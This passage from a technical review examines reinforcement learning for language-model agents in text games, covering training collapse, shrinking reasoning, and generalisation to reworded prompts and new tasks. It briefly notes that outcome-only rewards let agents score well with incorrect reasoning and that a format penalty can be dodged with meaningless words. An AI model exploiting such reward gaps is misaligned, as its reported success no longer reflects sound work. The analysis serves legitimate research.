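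Wang and colleagues identified several warning signs of collapse. One is a fall in the standard deviation of rewards among attempts from the same starting state, which means the attempts are turning out more alike. With PPO in Frozen Lake, it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Sudden changes in entropy were another early sign, while a slow, steady decline accompanied successful learning. Spikes in gradient size, which determines how strongly an update changes the weights, came last, and agents rarely recovered after them. In Sokoban there was almost no warning, since the standard deviation and the average reward fell together near step 10.

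Their main remedy was to train only on the starting states where the agent's attempts had the most varied rewards. With PPO in Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of states extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. The filtering helped GRPO less.

They also removed the KL penalty and raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, leaving the lower limit unchanged. Both changes delayed collapse and improved the best success rate. The higher limit helps rare choices recover: if a choice's probability rose by the maximum factor each round, it could go from 0.13% to over 50% in 25 rounds, compared with 33 under the old limit.

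Fresh data helped as well. Agents that trained on each batch once learned faster than those that reused it for five or ten updates.

### When reward covers only the outcome

The RAGEN agents' reasoning also became shorter during training. In the bandit task, its average length fell from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps, and in Sokoban from 307 to 90. When Wang and colleagues reversed the bandit's payoffs, so that the arms' names suggested the wrong choice, the reasoning shrank less, from 69 tokens to 31.

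Reasoning still helped in the bandit task, where agents with it scored 100% and agents without it scored 81%. In Sokoban it made almost no difference, and success rates were about 21% either way. Some agents described the puzzle incorrectly and still earned high rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward based only on the outcome can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they call for rewards that also depend on the reasoning. The only part of their own reward that depended on the text itself was a penalty of 0.1 for a missing or invalid format, which an agent can avoid by writing a few meaningless words in the right format.

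Dividing the loss by the episode's length may have contributed, because each token in a successful 100-token episode then gets three times as much reinforcement as each token in a successful 300-token episode. This favours shorter successes, but also punishes short failures more per token. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of the reward.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, shows that reasoning can become useless without becoming repetitive. With $X$ for the prompt and $Z$ for the reasoning, they split the total variety of reasoning into two parts:

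$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z|X)$ measures how much the reasoning text $Z$ varies for the same prompt $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. An agent that picks one of ten stock paragraphs at random in every situation has an $H(Z|X)$ of 2.3 nats but an $I(X;Z)$ of zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

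One way to test whether reasoning depends on the prompt is to calculate how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in a batch. If the prompt that produced the reasoning rarely gives it the highest probability, the reasoning depends little on the situation. With 64 prompts, chance would pick the right one 1.6% of the time. In training runs with a three-billion-parameter model, this dependence fell well before the success rate did, while entropy for each prompt stayed high. Across runs, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The measure is a better warning sign than entropy, but far from a reliable predictor.

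Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to updates that carry little information about the task. When all attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards, reward contributes little to the gradient, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus remain just as strong and act in the same way on every prompt. The researchers measured this pattern by sorting prompts by how much their rewards varied.

They also trained four agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The more varied the rewards in an agent's quarter, the better it performed and the more its reasoning depended on the prompt. This is good evidence that varied rewards matter. It is less certain that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus make reasoning less dependent on the prompt, because changing their strength altered entropy but hardly affected that dependence.

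Training only on prompts with varied rewards raised PPO's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in Frozen Lake. With GRPO, the success rate rose by 9 points in Sokoban but fell by 3 in Frozen Lake. The benefit also disappeared when Wang and colleagues made at least 80% of the movement in Frozen Lake random. Rewards then vary because of luck, and selecting prompts by how much their rewards vary can't separate luck from informative differences between choices.

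### Reasoning first and acting first

Removing the reasoning altogether sometimes improves training. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop with and without reasoning before each command. They measured action entropy, the average entropy of the command's tokens, and found it was lower when the model reasoned first. They call this exploration contraction and argue that it makes the policy settle too early.

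The proposed remedy, ActRe, has two stages. In the first, the model writes a command and then justifies it, with a higher sampling temperature for the tokens that determine which command it chooses. In the second, it reasons before acting, as usual. The table compares success rates.

| Model and environment | GRPO with reasoning | GRPO without reasoning | ActRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 73% | 84% | 83% |
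| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 78% | 87% | 86% |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 66% | 73% | 69% |

ActRe beats ordinary GRPO in every row, but leaving out the reasoning works about as well as ActRe, and better for the larger model in WebShop. Small differences mean little, since GRPO scores 57% instead of 60% in the third row in Zhang and Zhang's separate comparison with ActRe. ActRe's main advantage is that the final agent still explains its moves before making them.

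Reasoning hurt performance with GRPO and its variant DAPO, but not in general. It roughly doubled GPT-4o's success rate in ALFWorld without any training, from 23% to 45%, and also helped models trained by behavioural cloning. With PPO, removing reasoning made little difference, sometimes helping slightly and sometimes hurting slightly.

Action entropy measured after reasoning can fall even if the agent still tries as many different commands. Suppose an agent's reasoning favours "turn left" half the time and "turn right" half the time, and the agent always follows it. Once the reasoning is written, the entropy of the command is zero. Over many attempts, the agent still tries both directions equally often, with an entropy of 0.69. To show that the agent tries fewer commands, researchers would have to sample many complete responses to the same prompt and count the different commands. The GRPO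 results are consistent with such a decline, but without reasoning the command also makes up more of the output, so reward may act on it more directly.

*Incentivizing both Grounding and Reasoning in Large Language Models* also tests reasoning, using LLaMA-based agents trained with PPO in BabyAI-Text. Reasoning before acting made the agents easier to interpret but didn't improve sample efficiency, and the agents then underwent a "reasoning collapse". This agrees with the Sokoban result. In a small grid with a few commands, an agent can learn to move well without writing anything down, so reward gives it little incentive to keep reasoning.

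### Too few attempts, too many updates

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards work well and that common training settings cause most of the problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python code to operate simulated everyday applications. The agent received a reward of 1 if its result passed every test and 0 otherwise.

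According to Pu and colleagues, training first fails because researchers sample too few attempts at each task. For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight attempts contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO requires, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Pu and colleagues therefore used groups of 32 and kept the hardest tasks, which earlier researchers had left out as harmful.

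Training then fails because the agent revisits a small pool of tasks many times and its choices narrow. Pu and colleagues call this policy drift, meaning that the agent's sampling moves away from what the update assumes, not just that it differs from the pretrained model. They made only one update per batch, added a weak KL penalty, and gave every token the same weight regardless of episode length.

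The trained model solved 79.5% of the standard test tasks. With more turns and a longer text limit, it solved 83.2%, compared with 32.4% for the untrained model under the same limits. Pu and colleagues then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score of 79.5% |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 points |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
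| No KL penalty | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each episode first | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | −1.8 |

The two largest effects support their account, but neither comparison isolates the cause, because the run with groups of eight also made only a quarter as many attempts in total, and the run with two updates per batch made twice as many updates. Each row comes from a single run, and the loss of 1.8 points is about three of the 168 test tasks. The experiment shows that training settings can matter a great deal even when the outcome reward is the same, but it doesn't reliably rank the smaller effects.

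The clearest conflict with the RAGEN experiments concerns the KL penalty. Removing it helped in RAGEN but led to a lower score in AppWorld. The AppWorld runs with and without the penalty were almost identical until about step 70. After that, entropy without the penalty fell to 0.038 and the score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%. With the penalty, entropy stayed at 0.217 and the score reached 87.3%.

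Both results can be right, because the training setups differed. Pu and colleagues trained on the same 90 tasks at every one of 90 steps, which gave their agent many chances to overtrain on the solutions it already produced most often. They also set the penalty coefficient to 0.0001, a tenth of the value in RAGEN. A stronger penalty can keep a small model close to a poor starting policy in an unfamiliar puzzle, though Pu and colleagues used 0.01 when they trained a different model to repair software.

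### Separating reward from training settings

The collapse of performance in RAGEN depends largely on the training settings. Choosing more informative starting states and changing the clipping limit delayed or prevented it while success in the game still earned the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the collapse. The results on reused data in AppWorld and RAGEN agree with each other and with the instability that Tan and colleagues saw when they trained TWOSOME repeatedly on the same batch.

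Schmied and colleagues found that models were already greedy in bandit tasks before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not cause this greediness. Training on reward reduced it, and an extra reward for choosing untried arms reduced it further, so what is rewarded clearly matters here.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Frozen Lake and other environments. The untrained model did not catch up with the trained one when both had many attempts at each task, so training had not simply made the agent more reliable at the expense of variety. If training had only concentrated the agent on solutions it could already find, the untrained model should have caught up.

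The trained model's individual moves were no better on average, however. Zhu and colleagues calculated the exact value of each possible move in Frozen Lake and compared the trained and untrained models' choices in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 43% of them. After a deliberate wrong move, it chose better in 66% and went on to succeed 51% of the time, compared with 39% for the untrained model. Rewarding the final outcome had mainly improved its recovery from mistakes, so its lead shrank or disappeared when it had few turns.

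Rewarding each move by its exact value largely corrected this weakness in Frozen Lake. Zhu and colleagues also reduced it across their tasks without rewarding individual moves, by varying the number of turns allowed during training.

It is harder to tell why the reasoning gets shorter. An outcome reward gives an agent no direct incentive to preserve reasoning that doesn't affect its success, but averaging the loss within each episode may also shorten the text. Researchers could train agents on the same puzzles and rewards with both ways of averaging and compare the length of their reasoning. If it shrank equally in both, the averaging would not be the cause.

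## Whether the learned behaviour survives changes of wording

An agent that reliably reaches the green ball may have learned how positions and movements relate in its world, or it may have learned only to choose "go forward" when a familiar kind of prompt contains familiar phrases. Both would earn the same reward in training. To tell them apart, researchers change the wording without changing the game or training the agent further.

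Carta and colleagues ran such tests on two trained Flan-T5 agents, each of which played 1,000 episodes per test. Most tests used the mixture of BabyAI-Text tasks from training, but the French ones used only the task of going to an object.

| Tasks | Change of wording | Before training | After training | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | None | 11% | 89% | 15% |
| Mixture | New nouns (chair, table, car) | 9% | 87% | 15% |
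| Mixture | New adjectives (vermillion, jade, cyan) | 16% | 87% | 15% |
| Mixture | Invented nouns and adjectives (dax, xolo, faze) | 11% | 88% | 15% |
| Mixture | Synonyms for the commands | 2% | 12% | 15% |
| Go to an object | None | 27% | 81% | 30% |
| Go to an object | Commands in French | 26% | 15% | 30% |
| Go to an object | Everything in French | 3% | 2% | 30% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text differs from it in two places. The main text reports a 13% fall in success with invented words, while the appendix shows a fall from 89% to 88%. With synonyms for the commands, the untrained model's success rate is 1% in the main text and 2% in the appendix.

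### New names for objects

The trained agent did about as well with a "faze dax" as with a "red key". It also succeeded in 87% of episodes whose goals named objects it had seen in the rooms but never had as a target in training, such as the green ball. Carta and colleagues take this as support for functional grounding. They think the agent has learned what the words for the room's geometry mean in the game, including "steps" as a measure of distance.

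The tests support a narrower claim because each new name replaced the old one everywhere, in both the goal and the description. If the goal is "go to the faze dax" and the description places a faze dax three steps forward, the agent only has to match the words and read the position next to them, without knowing what a dax is. This is still a useful skill, and it rules out the agent having memorized a response to each object. But none of the English tests changed the words for positions, for example by writing "two tiles to your left" instead of "2 steps left", so they don't show whether the agent understands positions or reacts to particular phrases about them.

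Carta and colleagues also used invented words to compare reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning. For this comparison, they trained Flan-T5 only on the task of going to an object and gave each method 400,000 steps of play. One cloned agent copied the moves of the agent trained by reinforcement learning, and the other copied a scripted bot that always succeeds.

| Training | Usual words | Invented words |
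|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 82% | 74% |
| Cloning the bot | 73% | 63% |
| Cloning the trained agent | 69% | 70% |

With the invented words, the success rate fell by 8 points for the reinforcement-learning agent and by 10 for the copy of the bot. Carta and colleagues conclude that the change affected the reinforcement-learning agent less, but the difference is too small to support this, since the confidence intervals for the cloned agents are plus or minus 7 or 8 points. The copy of the trained agent didn't lose anything. Reinforcement learning reached the highest success rate with both wordings, though the training settings may explain part of its lead. Carta and colleagues trained the cloned agents with a single pass through the data, using a learning rate taken from the original training of Flan-T5 that was 500 times as high as PPO's.

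### New words in the goal alone

A person may ask for a "novel" when the game lists a "book", so the agent can't match identical words and has to use what it knows about their meaning. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested this in ALFWorld. They reworded 226 goals to produce 6,554 new instructions and left the game's own descriptions and commands unchanged.

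The trained agents were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They were trained with PPO, GRPO and two newer methods, GiGPO and StraTA. GiGPO assigns credit more finely than GRPO, and StraTA adds abstract strategies. Success rates fell by between 32% and 52% relative to their original levels. The table gives success rates for the larger model. In the second column, the request in a goal may be reworded, but the objects keep their original names.

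| Training | Original goals | Reworded goals, same object names | Object synonyms | Object synonyms with BINDIntent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 23% | 4% | 12% |
| PPO | 86% | 74% | 11% | 46% |
| GRPO | 76% | 68% | 20% | 44% |
| GiGPO | 96% | 89% | 12% | 58% |
| StraTA | 92% | 90% | 15% | 44% |

Object synonyms reduced performance by far the most, although the models could usually match them to the original names. Kim and colleagues gave each model a synonym and the complete list of ALFWorld labels and asked for the matching label. The seven-billion-parameter models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance, and reinforcement learning hardly changed this. But in the game, the trained agents often failed to take a visible target when the goal used a synonym. They took it in only 20% to 56% of cases, compared with over 90% when the goal used its original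 name.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to partial observability. An agent looking for a "novel" that sees a "book" can't rule out an object called "novel" in a drawer it hasn't opened. To help the agent decide whether the two words match, they built BINDIntent, a small program that compares the word in the goal with the labels the agent has seen so far. It accepts a match more readily as fewer places remain unexplored, then replaces the word in the goal with the game's label, without changing the model's weights.

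With this help, the GiGPO agent's success on object synonyms rose from 12% to 58%. The agent could therefore still find, carry and place objects, but the unfamiliar name had kept it from using those skills. Success remained well below 89%, perhaps because the program sometimes chose the wrong object or waited too long.

The untrained model also did badly with synonyms, keeping about a fifth of the success rate it had with the original object names. The trained agents kept between 14% and 29%, so reinforcement learning didn't clearly increase the share of success lost when the names changed. It greatly improved play with the original names, but only a small part of that improvement carried over to the synonyms.

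Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks. Replacing object names with synonyms lowered the average score of four trained agents from 50.9 to 29.9, while rewording the requested action made little difference.

### New names for commands

Carta and colleagues replaced "go forward" with "move ahead", "turn left" with "rotate left", "pick up" with "take", "drop" with "release", and "toggle" with "switch". They used only replacements that Flan-T5 had classified as synonyms when prompted. The trained agent's success rate fell from 89% to 12%.

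The untrained model scored 2% with the same synonyms, so Carta and colleagues argue that training also improved the agent's use of related words. But the trained agents' mean score of 12% is no better than random play. The confidence interval is plus or minus 12 points, which implies that the two agents scored about 7% and 17%. A model that gets stuck on useless commands could improve from 2% to 12% by getting stuck less often, without learning what any of the new commands do.

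GLAM's action scoring helps explain why new command names hurt performance so much more than new object names. "Move ahead" was never on the list of commands scored during training, so no update directly taught the model when to prefer it to "rotate left". What the model learned about the original commands could have transferred to the new ones through the shared weights, but the training objective didn't require this.

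Length bias may also have contributed, since GLAM's unnormalized scores may have favoured "take" over the two-word "pick up". The untrained model fell from 11% to 2%, so overfitting in training can't be the only cause. Repeating the test with word normalization would show how much of the fall comes from the scoring rule.

With everything in French, the trained agent scored 2% and the untrained model 3%, so training can hardly have destroyed an ability to play in French. Carta and colleagues suggest that the low score came from changing too many words at once. When they changed only the commands to French, the trained agent scored 15%, which they interpret as a sign that training generalizes to related words in other languages. But the untrained model scored 26% on this test, so training had made the agent worse with French commands, at least in an otherwise English prompt.

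Newer work on behavioural cloning shows that renaming commands doesn't always make performance collapse. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced command names with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but the prompt still described what each command does. They tested models before and after training on recorded games played by stronger agents. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

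| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | None | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| ALFWorld | Cloning | 51 | 37 | 38 |
| BabyAI | None | 47 | 58 | 71 |
| BabyAI | Cloning | 80 | 80 | 84 |

In ALFWorld, cloning made the model better with the old names and worse with new ones. Another model, AgentLM-14b, had its score in a web shop fall from 61 to 4 when Gu and colleagues used synonyms. They found that cloned agents may keep using the old names, which the game no longer accepts. Flan-T5 couldn't make this mistake because it could only choose from a list that used the new names.

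In BabyAI, the cloned Qwen3 model did no worse even when the commands were meaningless symbols, so Flan-T5's collapse wasn't inevitable in this kind of game. But Qwen3 is newer and about ten times as large, had a description of each command and learned by cloning, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the result. A drop after renaming isn't always due to fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini, which wasn't trained on these recordings, fell from 36 to 1 in the web shop when the commands had meaningless names.

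### The format of the prompt

A prompt can also change its layout while the names of objects and commands stay the same. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, call the resulting failure prompt overfitting: the agent succeeds with the format used in training and does much worse with another that carries the same information. Several of them had also worked on GLAM. They wrote five formats:

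- P0 has labelled lines for the possible commands, the goal, the observation and the inventory (what the agent is carrying), in that order.
- P1 has the same labelled lines in a different order.
- P2 puts each part between an opening and a closing tag, as in an XML file.
- P3 presents everything as continuous prose, with a short introduction to the game.
- P4 has new section names, another order and an introduction. The agents never saw it in training.

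The experiments trained two Flan-T5 models, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion, using PPO and action scoring with token normalization. The environments were BabyAI-Text and the medium-difficulty tidying games of TextWorld Commonsense. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with five runs per setting.

In the tidying game, both Flan-T5 models trained on the P0 format succeeded in over 90% of episodes with that format, compared with at most 45% before training. GPT-Neo's success rate rose from at most 20% to about 85%. Changing the format after training lowered success by more than 30% in some cases, such as when switching from P0 to P3 in the tidying game and from P0 to P2 in BabyAI-Text. The agents also took longer routes. In one example, an agent with the P2 format switched back and forth between two commands four times before finishing the task.

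Larger models had the same problem. When Aissi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on P0 in the tidying game, it scored 90% with P0, 72% with P1, 75% with P2 and 79% with P3. The figures for a 2.7-billion-parameter Flan-T5 were 93%, 89%, 84% and 74%. P1, which simply changes the order, was the hardest new format for LLaMA-7B and the easiest for Flan-T5, so the ranking of formats by difficulty depends on the model.

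Aissi and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning produces only superficial updates. Their average success rates over the four formats, P0 to P3, don't fully support such a strong conclusion. The last column is for a contrastive loss, a remedy that also uses all four formats.

| Model and environment | Before training | Trained on P0 | Trained on P0 to P3 | Trained on P0 with contrastive loss |
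|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 million, tidying | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| 780 million, tidying | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| 78 million, BabyAI-Text | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| 780 million, BabyAI-Text | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

After training on P0 in the tidying game, the 780-million-parameter model averaged 83% across the four formats, up from 38% before training. Even if it scored 100% with P0, it must have averaged at least 77% with P1, P2 and P3, so most of what it learned with one format worked with the others. In BabyAI-Text, the same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for the other formats, compared with 41% before training, so much less may have carried over. One possible reason is that every command in the tidying game names its objects and places, as in "take clean mug from dining table". The model can connect such a command to ordinary knowledge in any format, whereas whether "turn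 left" is right depends on the positions in the description.

### What happens inside the model

Aissi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal representations of the prompts. They compared these using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the smallest model before training, different situations in the same format had an average similarity of 0.992, while the same situation in two formats had only 0.376. The representations seemed to depend more on the format than on what was happening in the game.

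Training on P0 hardly changed these numbers, which became 0.991 within a format and 0.382 between formats, so the pretrained model had already separated the formats. This separation isn't enough on its own to cause prompt overfitting. After training on all four formats, the similarity between formats was still only 0.371, yet the agent played the tidying game about equally well with each of them. The model may also be able to distinguish situations within a format despite the similarity of 0.992, because two prompts in the same format share most of their text and the small remaining difference may contain all the information the agent needs.

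They also calculated saliency, an estimate of how strongly each part of the prompt influences the probability of the most likely command. After training on P0, the smallest model relied mainly on the goal with P0 prompts, but on other parts of the prompt when the format changed. Training on all four formats didn't remove these differences. This fits the similarity results, since the agent could learn to play well with each format without processing them all the same way.

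Finally, Aissi and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions about household tasks, such as which of a highlighter, crackers, laundry detergent and a cupcake is related to washing clothes. They also asked how many objects were in a place after a series of events.

| Training | Household questions | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 9% |
| P0 | 49% | 13% |
| P0 to P3 | 50% | 25% |
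| P0 with contrastive loss | 63% | 52% |

Aissi and colleagues treat the small gains in the second row as further evidence of superficial updates. But the agent was rewarded for choosing commands, and it doesn't need to answer questions about laundry detergent to tidy a kitchen well. A question is also a new prompt format, so a low score may reflect difficulty with the format rather than missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues show the reverse case, in which a model can answer a question about a synonym and still not act on the answer.

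### Training for the same response to different wordings

The contrastive loss is meant to make the model represent a situation similarly in every format. Let $d_{same}$ be the squared distance between the representations of one situation in two formats, and $d_{diff}$ the squared distance between the representations of two different situations. The loss is the average of

$$\max(0,\ d_{same} - d_{diff} + 1).$$

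The loss is zero when the distance between different situations, $d_{diff}$, exceeds the distance between two versions of the same situation, $d_{same}$, by at least 1. If $d_{same}$ is 3 and $d_{diff}$ is 2.5, the loss is 1.5, and training reduces it by moving the two versions closer together or the different situations further apart. Aissi and colleagues added this loss to the PPO loss with a weight of 0.5. The agent still played only with P0, and they used the other formats only for the comparison. They applied the loss to the first token's representation in an early layer, which left the later layers free to learn the task.

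For the smallest model, the similarity between formats rose from 0.376 to 0.806, and saliency became more even across formats. With P4, a format neither method had used in training, the contrastive loss led to higher success in the tidying game than playing with all four training formats did. The success rates were 92% versus 77% for the smallest model, 86% versus 80% for the 780-million-parameter model, and 76% versus 66% for GPT-Neo.

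The middle model's six-point gain is small given its spread of five or six points. P4 also isn't entirely new, since it opens with the same introduction to the game as P3. The remedy worked less well in BabyAI-Text, where GPT-Neo still did worse with P3 and the 780-million-parameter model averaged slightly less than it did after playing with all four formats. Still, the results with P4 show that an agent can become less dependent on the layout without playing in many layouts.

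*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) applies a similar idea to the agent's choices instead of its representations. The method shows the model the same situation with two sets of command names, with a known mapping between them, and penalizes the KL divergence between the action probabilities under each set. This made AgentLM robust to new names for its web-shop commands, the kind of change that had ruined its performance in Gu and colleagues' tests.

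With this method, a command name that misrepresents what the command does still misleads the trained agent, and the same limit applies to synonyms in general. When Carta and colleagues swapped "turn left" and "turn right", Flan-T5 could learn what the swapped names meant because it went on learning from reward. An agent whose weights no longer change needs an extra step that translates commands into standard names, or has to work out the new meanings from what happens after each command.

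### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Training on reward can also change how a language model represents the meaning of words. Gruppi and colleagues studied this with RoBERTa and ALBERT, using these language models only as encoders that turned the text into vectors. A separate network, similar to DRRN, used the vectors to estimate the Q-value of each command. One version froze the encoder's weights and trained only this network on reward, while the other trained both.

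The agents with frozen encoders learned better than the fine-tuned ones in the tidying games and in *Zork I*, where the fine-tuned versions never settled at a high score. Four other Jericho games showed the same trend. Gruppi and colleagues attribute this to semantic degeneration, the loss of relationships between words that the model had learned in pretraining. In a plot of RoBERTa's word vectors after training on *Zork I*, "bloody axe" had moved towards "kitchen", a term that appears close to it in the game in a situation that earns a reward. "Egg" and "nest" had moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses.

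When the games' text was reworded, either with a paraphrasing model or by replacing words with synonyms and more general terms, the agent with the frozen RoBERTa encoder scored about as well as before, while the fine-tuned agent's score in *Zork I* fell. A hashed agent, which represented text as random numbers, couldn't score at all in the reworded *Zork I*.

The agent with the frozen ALBERT encoder still scored lower in easy and hard tidying games when the objects came from outside the training vocabulary. Its score fell from 0.96 to 0.64 in the easy games and from 0.41 to 0.16 in the hard ones, but barely changed at medium difficulty (0.66 to 0.65).

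The moving word vectors show drift, but they don't establish that it caused the poor scores. Gruppi and colleagues also point out that while the encoder changes, the separate network receives new vectors for the same text, so it has to learn from inputs whose meaning shifts. This could ruin training even if "kitchen" and "bloody axe" kept a sensible relationship. The plot is also weak evidence about distances, because it compresses vectors with hundreds of dimensions into two.

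Researchers could separate the explanations by freezing the encoder after fine-tuning and training a new Q-value network on its outputs. If the new agent learned well and coped with paraphrases, the shifting inputs would have been the main problem. If it also did badly, lost word meanings would be the better explanation.

GLAM also updated every weight of its language model, but it learned quickly and handled new nouns. It kept the pretrained output layer, so it didn't rely on a new network to choose commands. The version with new action heads learned slowly at first, which also suggests that connecting a language model to a new network can itself be a problem.

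### Functional grounding or superficial updates

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Functional grounding concerns how a model uses words in one environment, so it doesn't require the model to handle words that the environment never used. Flan-T5 met this standard for simple movement tasks. Its success with invented names and the large improvement that Aissi and colleagues measured with unfamiliar formats in the tidying game are both more than a superficial update would predict.

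In the tests with synonyms, the agents could use their skills when the new words in the prompt matched each other, but often failed when they had to connect a new word to an old one, either to recognize the target or to choose a command. Flan-T5 tended to approach whatever object the goal named, as long as it could express its choice in the six phrases from training.

Retraining an agent that fails after a change of wording would show how much skill it still has. Researchers could take the agent that scored 12% with synonymous commands, train it further with those commands and count the steps it needs to return to 89%. They would also count the steps the original Flan-T5 needs to reach that score with the same commands. If the experienced agent learned much faster, it would have kept its knowledge of the game and lacked only the new words. If both needed about the same number of steps, the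 first round of training would have taught the agent little beyond when to use the old phrases.

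## Whether the learned behaviour carries over to new tasks and environments

A learned disposition should show when the task itself changes, not only when the wording does. The hardest test is a game built differently from the one used in training. Researchers have tested trained agents on tasks that differ from their training to varying degrees, from a new combination of familiar instructions to an online shop for agents trained in a grid world.

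### A new combination of known instructions

Carta and colleagues asked the trained Flan-T5 to pick up two objects in a stated order. Its training tasks had included picking up a single object and picking up one object before going to another. The trained model succeeded in 12% of episodes with the new instruction, compared with 7% for the untrained model and 5% for random play.

This result is weak evidence about whether the model can combine skills, because one of the skills was already weak. The model picked up single objects reliably but succeeded in only about 20% of the two-part tasks from training. The new instruction is even harder, since the model has to put down the first object before picking up the second. Even a model that combined its skills perfectly might score well below 20%. Carta and colleagues give much the same explanation for the low score.

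The prompt may have made the task harder too. It includes only the last three observations and two actions, so once the agent has put down the first object and walked a few steps, nothing in the prompt shows that the first half is done. The agent can avoid this by carrying the first object to the second. A fairer test would give three-part instructions to an agent that reliably follows two-part ones.

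### New tasks in the same house

Tan and colleagues tested TWOSOME on eight unfamiliar tasks in VirtualHome, with 100 episodes each. In four of them, the trained agent had to heat cheese, a hamburger, an apple pie or a pizza instead of the pancake used in training, and it succeeded every time. In two others, it had to put dishes in the dishwasher or clothes in the washing machine. The untrained LLaMA-7B did clearly worse on these two than on the food tasks, but the trained agent still completed them. All six tasks take nearly the same steps as heating a pancake, so the agent could reuse the order of actions it had learned and change only the nouns.

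In the last two tests, Tan and colleagues gave the agent trained to heat a pancake the task of preparing an evening in front of the television, and vice versa. The pancake agent succeeded in 97% of the television episodes, compared with 45% for the untrained model in earlier measurements. The reverse swap is less informative because the untrained model already succeeded in 81% of pancake episodes.

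The overlap between the two tasks may help explain the 97%. Of the 17 commands in the television task, the four for walking between rooms also occur in the pancake task, and nine more combine a familiar verb phrase ("reach for", "move to", "grab" or "put") with a new noun. An agent that has learned to reach for a pancake before grabbing it could easily do the same with a carton of milk. Only the commands for switching the television on and off, sitting down and standing up are entirely new. The pancake task also doesn't teach an agent to put something down because both its hands are full.

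The agent also had plenty of room for error, with 50 steps for a task that takes 11. The untrained model already preferred the right command in eight of the 11 situations along the learned route. Pancake training may have only made the agent follow its existing preferences more consistently. That would help in those eight situations, but an agent that was too consistent would get stuck in the other three. Running the untrained model at a lower sampling temperature would show how much of the improvement comes from consistency alone.

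### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues tested transfer more systematically with their Qwen2.5 models. Besides BabyAI and ALFWorld, they used WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (making Minecraft items from ingredients). They split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard groups by how often the untrained seven-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained on one group and tested on both. The table gives this model's scores on the hard tasks, averaged over eight attempts at each.

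| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced over 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. The share was 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Agents also became more efficient. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8.

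The way Xi and colleagues defined difficulty helps explain why transfer was so strong. A task counts as hard if the untrained model usually fails it, for whatever reason. If the model fails because it misuses the commands, training on easy tasks can teach it to use them correctly. Scores on hard SearchQA tasks stayed low whatever the training, probably because the model lacked something that practice with the commands doesn't teach, such as background knowledge.

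Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks first and then on hard ones. They write that this order gives the best results in most cases, but it had the highest overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment. Its lead was often small, as in BabyAI, where the smaller model scored 89.3 with this order and 87.3 with easy tasks alone.

### From one environment to another

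Transfer was much weaker when the environment changed. Xi and colleagues trained the models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. These are the scores of the larger model:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
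| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
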